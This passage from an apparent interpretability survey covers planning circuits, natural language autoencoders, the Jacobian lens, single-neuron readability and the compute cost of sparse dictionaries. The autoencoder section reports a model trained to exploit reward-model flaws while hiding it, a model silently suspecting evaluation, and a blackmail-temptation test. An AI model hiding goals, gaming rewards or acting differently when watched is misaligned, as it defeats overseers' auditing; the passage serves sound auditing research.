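The two-step capital circuit has the best support outside Claude, with similar circuits reported in models from two other companies. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, write that multi-step circuits in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 look similar to Claude's. *ADAG* (2026) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B also retrieves the state first and then its capital.

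The automatic method of Patel and colleagues also found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step capital questions, so the Dallas prompt is unlikely to have been a lucky choice. Because the questions all have the same form, the result is only weak evidence about other kinds of multi-step reasoning.

Evidence for planning depends more on the task. Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom works at Anthropic, tested for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active and made "an" more likely. Setting such features to zero made the model less accurate on examples that needed "an". The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features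 fixed, so features for the planned word seem to act partly through other features that produce the article.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features but often didn't use them successfully. Multiplying the features' strength by five greatly improved the models' answers on the "an" examples they had got wrong. This planning extends only one or two words ahead, a much shorter distance than in Haiku's couplet.

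### Three attempts to repeat the rhyming result

For rhymes, the open-model studies reach different conclusions, partly because they intervene in different places and use different tests of planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan*, steered 23 open models with difference vectors instead of transcoder features. They chose a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, added a vector there for the change from one rhyme to another, and let the model write the second line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, used cross-layer transcoder features for particular rhyme words and steered at the line break, as in the Haiku experiment.

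| Study | Models | Did the rhyme change? | Did the rest of the line lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Yes, in most models about as often as they normally rhyme | Yes, more often than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Yes, in about 40% of cases in the larger models | No strong evidence |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No | No, only the start of the line changed |

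Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models from 1 billion parameters up. But a change of rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model had chosen a word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 does little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, it attends back to the end of the first line and copies the rhyme sound from there. Altering the sound at the end of the first line would therefore change the rhyme even if the model chose the rhyming word only when it had to write it.

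The better test is whether the middle of the line makes the model more likely to end on the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared second lines that their models had written with and without steering toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and steered the model toward the new rhyme as it filled in the ending. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. A weak tendency to write toward a rhyme could show up in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's.

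Jacopin's intervention changed the new line but not its rhyme. In one set of tests on Gemma, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not move toward it. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" was the poem's original rhyme.

Those tests could have missed a plan held in features that Jacopin didn't find. Jacopin therefore took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the entire activation at the following line break from one poem to the other, at every layer. When Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line, it switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could easily explain. This test needed no features or transcoder, but it left the last word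 of the third line in place, so Gemma could still take the rhyme directly from that word, as Qwen3 does.

Haiku seems to represent particular candidate words at the line break, whereas these smaller models mostly seem to keep a rhyme sound available and select the word later. Hanna and Ameisen did find features for specific upcoming words in a small minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, usually for short phrases such as "in the night". Jacopin treats the negative result as limiting where the Haiku finding applies, not refuting it, because planning may appear only in larger models. Testing that properly would require open models closer to Haiku's ability, with transcoders good enough to find a planned word.

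## Reading activations without a sparse dictionary

Researchers using a sparse dictionary can describe an activation only in terms of the features found during training, which leave out many concepts, including some of the London boroughs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite these unpredictable gaps as a reason to look for other methods, along with the fixed list of features and the need for someone to work out what each one means.

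Three projects from 2026 read activations without a learned dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. It draws them from a fixed list, the model's own vocabulary, so they need no labels. In the third project, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, returns to single neurons and argues that most are readable as they are, which would remove the original reason for training dictionaries.

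### Training two models to pass an activation through text

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The researchers replace the usual numbers for one token in the prompt with the activation h, and the verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the layer h came from. It reads z, without access to h or the original text, and a learned formula turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

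Training tries to minimize the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. A sparse autoencoder's loss has the same first term, but an NLA passes the information through text instead of a list of feature strengths. The formula does not reward a description for being true, or even readable.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's outputs are discrete words, and gradients can't pass through them, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. If it writes three, with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average error is 0.4, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the third less likely.

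Plain copies of the model are a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarize what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these summaries, paired with the real activations. After this training, the NLAs typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps keep the descriptions readable.

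These percentages aren't comparable with the 65% for the Sonnet dictionaries. The models and layers differ, and the reconstructor is a language model, so it can supply information missing from the verbalizer's description. If a description mentions a comic rhyme about a rabbit, for example, the reconstructor can fill in much of what usually goes with such rhymes.

### Results on Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6

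The team trained NLAs for three Claude models, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Five tests measured whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find in the activations, such as a user's gender or occupation when the text implied it. Scores improved during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's increase from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

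The Opus NLA explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ too much to say why. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond what is in the text.

The two copies could also have developed a private code, in which paragraph order or odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. To test this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

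### How a description can be fluent and false

When the team gave Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, as expected if Opus had already planned the rhyme. But the descriptions also referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which isn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

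The training objective penalizes such errors only slightly. If an activation mainly represents Korean court history, the reconstructor can still produce roughly the right activation from a description that names the wrong chronicle. Because the verbalizer is a language model, it may also infer details that often occur together but aren't in the activation. False claims were common throughout training, and their rate stayed about the same.

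The team tested several ways to tell true claims from false ones, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge the claims:

| Check | Result for Opus 4.6 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the original text | Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations | Works only for claims about the text |
| See whether the claim recurs over the last ten tokens | Recurring claims were more likely to be true | Errors can recur too |
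| Delete the claim and rebuild the activation | Deleting true claims did more damage on average | Too noisy to judge a single claim |

Researchers can also steer the model by editing a description. In the couplet's description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation at the line break. Opus then ended the line in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention may simply have pushed Opus to say it.

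A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

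The most interesting claims are about what the model believes, and researchers can't check those against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the claim that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any of them expressed this suspicion. More than 5% of responses counted on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those 10, Opus never voiced the suspicion in its answers. In real coding sessions, 4% of responses counted. The measured rate of suspicion rose when the team steered Opus toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. The rate also fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic.

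The NLA measure responds to the right conditions, but it doesn't show how strong the suspicion is. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion in fewer responses than Opus expressed it in writing, partly because the 50 sampled tokens often didn't include those remarks.

### The automated auditing benchmark

For a practical test, the team used the model with a hidden goal that Lindsey and colleagues had also examined. In an earlier study, Samuel Marks, who also co-wrote the NLA paper, and colleagues had trained this version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. They trained it on text that included fake documents about 52 such flaws, then taught it to act on 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder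 or a search of the training data. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned about these flaws as a documented phenomenon, and noticing that it kept adding chocolate to recipes was not enough.

Agents with an NLA managed this without access to the training data, a result the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual habits, such as the chocolate habit, but none for the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they found the fake documents almost immediately and the NLA gave no benefit. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

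The comparison was somewhat uneven because the NLA started as a copy of the altered model. Neither tool trained on the fake documents, but the NLA's weights already contained what the model had learned from them. Some of its descriptions may therefore come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. That is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model was using at a particular moment, though perhaps not for an auditor who wants to know what it has learned. The descriptions do seem to depend on the activation, because NLAs at a later layer named specific habits but not the general idea.

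### What the Jacobian lens computes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, describes a simpler way to get words from an activation. The method looks for words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, next or later in the text.

If we change one number in a middle-layer activation slightly, the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones change too. The Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. The researchers computed it for 1,000 ordinary texts and averaged over texts and pairs of positions:

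J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ from t onward

Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual output steps, a rescaling ("norm") and a matrix U with one row per token:

scores = U · norm(J · h)

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the middle-layer activation as if it were the final one. Its results are similar in the last few layers but much less readable in earlier ones.

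Averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one prompt. Suppose a small change along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in two texts. The same change raises the score of "eight" by 1 in the first text, which asks about legs, but lowers it by 1 in the second. On average, the change raises "spider" by 2 and leaves "eight" unchanged, so the lens reads the direction as "spider".

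Every token thus has a direction at every layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the readouts become meaningful about a third of the way through the layers. Near the end, they mostly show the next token.

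### Evidence that the J-space carries reasoning

In one experiment, Sonnet had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" ranked high in the readout. When the researchers swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, Sonnet answered "Rugby". The lens picks directions by their effect on words, so this result isn't very surprising.

Questions with an unstated middle step are a better test. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, swapping the middle step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the "spider" direction is unlikely to work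 just because it already contains some of "eight".

To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues represented each concept by a difference of average activations, which doesn't require the lens. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest when naming a thought | New answer became the likeliest in two-step questions |
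|---|---|---|
| The token's lens direction | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for about 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and 10 to 15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. A method optimized to reproduce variance could easily miss it.

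Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, no number appeared in the readout while Sonnet was only breaking lines at the right width. Numbers appeared when it had to report the line length, and swapping them changed its answer but not where it broke lines, so Sonnet must also store the count outside the J-space, perhaps along a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

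The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words Sonnet was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Performance on math word problems dropped much less when Sonnet could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to keep in its activations.

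### Why "global workspace" is disputed

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity space that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has many of the functions of such a workspace but only some of its structure. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

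Anthropic invited outside comments on the paper, including one from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but point out several differences from the brain's workspace. Feedback loops sustain the contents of the workspace in the brain, while a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The J-space also holds about 25 active tokens, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. However, many of those tokens are near-synonyms, and later analyses suggest they represent about six separate ideas.

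Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of AI consciousness, accept in a commentary that the model can report and reason with some representations but not others. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system. The lens selects directions that influence what the model says, so "spider" and "Spanish" could both show up in it even if they affect later layers through separate mechanisms. The theory also requires specialized modules that all receive the same information, and the paper doesn't identify any.

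Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, considers the label the least interesting of the paper's claims. He is persuaded that models have something like a working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives an imperfect view of it. He and two junior researchers tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests of reporting a chosen item gave weak but positive results, and some of the multilingual tests worked well. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes or because Qwen is less capable.

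For two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Swapping a middle step such as "France" may therefore work partly because its direction resembles that of the answer, "Paris", an explanation that the Claude experiment seemed to exclude. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. The strongest evidence for hidden reasoning in the J-space therefore still comes from Anthropic's experiments on models that outsiders can't inspect.

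The Qwen work also shows that the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readout for ambiguous text, including puns and verse. Steering against them made Qwen miss more of the puns and rhymes, though the team chose the prompts by hand and calls the results preliminary. If an English-centered model has a similar representation but no single token for it, the standard lens will not show it.

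### Single neurons again

The lens and the NLA are both based on the assumption that single neurons are hard to read. Cammarata, who had helped create that view, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He and a colleague had found the image-model circuit that was used to introduce superposition as an explanation for mixed responses, and he later started OpenAI's project to label a language model's neurons automatically.

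In the original circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

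He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related functions during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If we saw only the trained neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied these mixtures. Its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks to combine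 unrelated concepts, those versions should have had the most mixed neurons, but they did not.

The evidence for language models is less developed. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

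In 2023, the OpenAI project had found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. It had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The new figure of 70% comes from work with much better AI tools and uses a different criterion, counting neurons with one main meaning. The rise therefore doesn't mean that forty times as many neurons would now pass the old test. The 90% figure for Qwen is for a different model and a different unit. The small sample matters less, since with 500 random neurons chance alone would shift a figure of 70% by only about four points either way.

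One of Cammarata's examples shows how the criteria differ. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. We could reasonably say it has one main job, but someone who knew only the label "Titanic" would fail to predict many of its weaker responses. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing, and he advises against relying too much on any one score.

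Nanda objects to this flexibility. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. Hindustan Times reports a further objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a dangerous role when active together with a neuron for socks, and labeling each separately wouldn't reveal that role.

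Even if Nanda is wrong about the labels, clean neurons would not remove all superposition. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons that write into a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so the directions they write must overlap, whatever each neuron does. The essay weakens the case that researchers must untangle an MLP before studying it, but they still need a method for reading activations in the residual stream.

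Cammarata has promised a technical companion paper covering models with up to trillions of parameters. It had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay in October. Until it does, outsiders have little basis for checking how he distinguished one job from several.

### What each method can miss

| | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A paragraph about one activation | A ranked list of tokens | A label for each neuron |
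| What it can miss | Information that the verbalizer can't put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor | Concepts without a single token, and information the model uses but isn't ready to report | Meanings that arise only when several neurons are active together, and what attention does |
| How it can mislead | Plausible details that are false | Irrelevant tokens, because the average Jacobian is only an approximation | A label that fits the strongest examples but not the weaker ones |

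These weaknesses would differ for an activation that represents a London borough such as Tower Hamlets. An NLA could write "Tower Hamlets", but it might name the wrong borough and still reconstruct the activation well. The Jacobian lens would probably show "London" and fragments of the name, because "Tower Hamlets" is unlikely to be a single token. One neuron might respond to London districts in general, and the other active neurons would indicate which borough.

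Neurons are more useful for studying how the model reached an answer, because they are part of its own computation. An NLA describes only what an activation contains at one point, and the lens also mainly reads intermediate results. Both are better suited to suggesting explanations that researchers then test by other means.

Nanda thinks agreement between the lens and NLAs gives some support to both, but he expects their results to be correlated anyway because both rely on how the model represents words. He also notes that in Anthropic's tests with auditing agents, the lens did about as well as NLAs in some settings but much worse at explaining why a model had switched languages or exploited flaws in its reward.

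## What the tools cost in compute, storage and human time

Even a good method for interpreting activations is of limited use if researchers only have the resources to apply it to a few sentences. To use a sparse dictionary, researchers have to train it, store the activations it is trained on, label its features, and interpret the results. The first three steps are done once per dictionary, but a person has to spend time interpreting the results for every new prompt.

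### Estimating the cost of training

A common rule of thumb for the cost of training a neural network is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An operation is one multiplication or addition. For each parameter and token, running the network takes about two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A sparse autoencoder has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every pairing of a feature with an entry of the activation. Ignoring the biases, this gives

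parameters ≈ 2 × activation width × number of features

The largest dictionaries in the first *Gemma Scope* have 1,048,576 features. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an activation has 3,584 entries, so a dictionary of that size has about 7.5 billion parameters, nearly as many as the model itself. Google DeepMind trained it on 16 billion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If it trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, that took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and training the dictionary added less than 0.2%.

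That dictionary covers one site in one layer. The model has 42 layers, and *Gemma Scope* covers three sites in each. A million-feature dictionary at all 126 sites would take about 9 × 10²² operations, or 21% of the model's training compute.

For this model, Google DeepMind trained million-feature dictionaries at only three layers of the residual stream, and used no more than 131,000 features and 8 billion tokens at most other sites. It also trained several versions of each dictionary with different numbers of active features, more than 2,000 SAEs in all. Assuming each dictionary has the same number of versions, the formula gives about 5.4 × 10²² operations for the full list, or roughly 13% of the 9-billion-parameter model's training compute.

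Google DeepMind's announcement puts the actual figure at about 15% of Gemma's training compute, not counting the compute a larger model used to generate labels for that training. The technical report gives the total as over 20% of the compute for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. By the same rule of thumb, both percentages come to between 6 and 7 × 10²² operations. The estimate is a little lower, perhaps because it leaves out the compute for running Gemma to produce the activations.

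A small group can train a single dictionary. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, a 131,000-feature SAE processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. The million-feature dictionary requires 16 times as many operations, so training it would take more than two weeks at the same speed.

### Storing the activations

Each activation of the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 14 kilobytes, at four bytes per number. Eight billion of them take about 104 tebibytes, which matches the roughly 100 that Google DeepMind reports for one site. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes), which the announcement compares to a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

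The team stored so much because generating activations can take more compute than training an SAE on them. Running the model on 4 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, around 25 times as many as training a single 16,000-feature SAE on the result. Storing the activations lets researchers try several settings without running the model again. Google DeepMind calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. A project that knows its settings in advance could train all its SAEs while the model runs and store no activations. Storage also has to be fast, since training one SAE requires reading more than a gibibyte per second.

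*Gemma Scope 2* needed about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first release. According to the announcement by McDougall and colleagues, the team trained over a trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the first release. Researchers who download the finished dictionaries avoid this training and storage, but only for the models Google chose.

### What more compute buys

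To decide how to divide compute between features and training steps, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to its number of features multiplied by its number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about the same factor. The best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. With ten times the compute, the best SAE therefore has a little more than √10, or 3.2, times as many features and trains for a little less than 3.2 times as many steps. The team used these trends to choose the number of training steps for the 34-million-feature SAE.

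Gao and colleagues found a similar power law for GPT-4 but questioned choosing an SAE by its error. Unlike a language model, which people train for its predictions, an SAE is trained for its features, and a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily just because it has more features to choose from. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how long SAEs take to converge, which is the point where further training barely reduces the error.

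For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew as about the 0.65 power of the number of features, n. Compute is proportional to features multiplied by tokens, so it grows as n to the power of 1.65. Doubling the number of features takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much compute.

They also fitted a formula for the share of variance that remains unexplained at convergence, with k active features per token:

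unexplained = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on n, so increasing the dictionary size can't remove it. The table combines the two results for k = 32. The last two rows are for dictionaries far larger than any the team trained.

| Features | Training compute | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 36% |
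| 16 million | About 100 times as much | 30% |
| 1 billion | About 90,000 times as much | 25% |
| No limit | – | 20% |

A hundredfold increase in compute improves this measure by six percentage points. The larger dictionary also has many more features to look up, which may matter more to someone searching for a rare concept.

### Whether a complete dictionary is affordable

Anthropic judged in 2024 that finding all the features in all the layers of Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did. The formulas make this plausible. Finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires about a billion live features, according to the rule for rare concepts described earlier. If the GPT-4 trend also holds for Gemma, training a billion-feature dictionary for one site of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 150 times the compute used to train the model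 itself.

This estimate extends a trend from one model to another and to a dictionary more than 60 times larger than any OpenAI tested. The true figure could well be higher, because Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break. If the number of tokens keeps growing more slowly than the number of features, each feature will end up with almost no training examples.

Some later improvements have reduced the resources needed. The largest Sonnet dictionary had nearly three features for every live one because so many were dead. OpenAI's methods cut this ratio to about 1.1. McDougall and colleagues saved training time by starting the training of the chat dictionaries from the base ones. They also used software that skips inactive features when computing a multi-layer dictionary's output. In principle, only the encoder's first calculation has to involve every feature, and it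 makes up a sixth of the operations counted in the rule of thumb.

OpenAI's tests on a series of models raised the estimate by showing that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds also overlap only partly, so one run might not be enough. Attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders need still more compute and storage, because each feature has a separate set of weights for every layer it writes to. In a 42-layer model, a feature writes to 21.5 layers on average. Including its encoder weights, it has 22.5 sets of weights, about 11 times as many as the two in an ordinary transcoder.

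According to McDougall and colleagues, skipping inactive features makes the compute for multi-layer dictionaries grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The number of parameters still grows quadratically, and the team had to split the weights across many chips.

Even if all these savings reduced the compute tenfold, a billion-feature dictionary for one of the 126 sites would still take 15 times the model's training compute. A complete dictionary therefore remains infeasible with current methods, but a useful partial one takes a small fraction of the model's training compute.

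### Labeling the features

Automatic labeling is cheap by comparison. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which introduces a structured language for describing features, estimates that labeling every feature in one set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost about $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. Two existing methods that write labels in ordinary English would cost $54 and $68 with GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o estimate is about 17 times higher because OpenAI charged that much more per token.

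Patel and colleagues paid about $0.60 to have GPT-5 mini describe and group 585 features of Gemma 2 2B, or about a tenth of a cent per feature. At that rate, labeling the 12 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $12,000.

Checking whether the labels are right takes more compute. To catch an overly broad label, a language model has to predict the feature's activity on many texts where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues found that this took an extremely large amount of compute with GPT-4 and tried a less demanding method that needs no language model. It finds the shortest ending of a text that still activates the feature, then tests which words in that ending can be replaced with a blank. The resulting pattern is easy to test on new text, but it can only describe sequences of words, so it would miss an abstract concept such as flattery.

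Labeling also takes time. *Gemma Scope 2*, by McDougall and colleagues, came out on December 19, 2025, but according to a notice on the online demo, Neuronpedia was still generating labels for the dictionaries and expected to finish by January 26.

### Hours per graph

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits in an attribution graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Patel and colleagues cite one to two researcher-hours for fully annotating a graph. Most of that time goes into reading the texts that activate each feature and deciding which features belong together.

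These figures are for graphs that explain a single output token. Explaining every token of a 300-token answer at two hours each would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. In practice, a researcher would pick a few important tokens. But if only a quarter of prompts give satisfying insight, as in the Haiku study, and failures take as long as successes, each useful explanation takes about eight hours.

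A dictionary can be trained once and used to study many prompts, but each new prompt takes more human time. Human time is therefore the main constraint for someone who already has a dictionary and wants to explain many answers.

### Automating the reading of graphs

Three projects from 2026 use language models for much of this work. Patel and colleagues used the simplest approach, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features.

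The team compared its groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B. One language model described each group in both sets, and a second model used the descriptions in two tests. In the first, it picked which one of ten features belonged to the group, and in the second, which five of ten texts activated the group.

| Who made the groups | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
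| People | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83% | 82% |
| Random grouping | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

High scores show that a short description can capture what the members of a group have in common, but not that the groups explain the model's answer, which is what a person spends hours trying to establish. The pipeline also doesn't account for how features influence one another, and its labels for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

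Automation is more clearly useful for choosing which graphs to examine. In the team's Wikipedia test, a language model narrowed 1,000 graphs to ten, and people found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. Annotating 1,000 graphs automatically costs about $50, or five cents each, while doing it by hand would take at least 1,000 hours.

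*ADAG* also doesn't require training a dictionary, because it builds its graphs from the model's own neurons. It groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and have similar effects on the possible next tokens. One language model then writes a label for each group, and another uses the label to predict those responses and effects. On graphs for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, predictions from the automatic labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the neurons' actual responses to the prompt, compared with 0.78 for human labels. For effects on the output, the average correlation was 0.81 with automatic labels and 0.65 with human labels.

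People still had to choose the number of groups, and the averages include some weak labels. For the group that promotes "Austin", the automatic label's correlation with the responses was 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human label. *ADAG* also found groups of neurons behind a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, which is closer to what an auditor needs than another example about capital cities. Steering those groups changed the model's behavior.

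*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that gets 20 prompts for a task and a list of the model components involved, such as attention heads. The agent proposes hypotheses about what the components do, designs experiments to test them, and revises its explanation. Earlier analyses of this kind took several researchers a substantial amount of time. But the agent is given the relevant components, and finding them can be a large part of the work for an unfamiliar behavior.

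### The cost of reading every token

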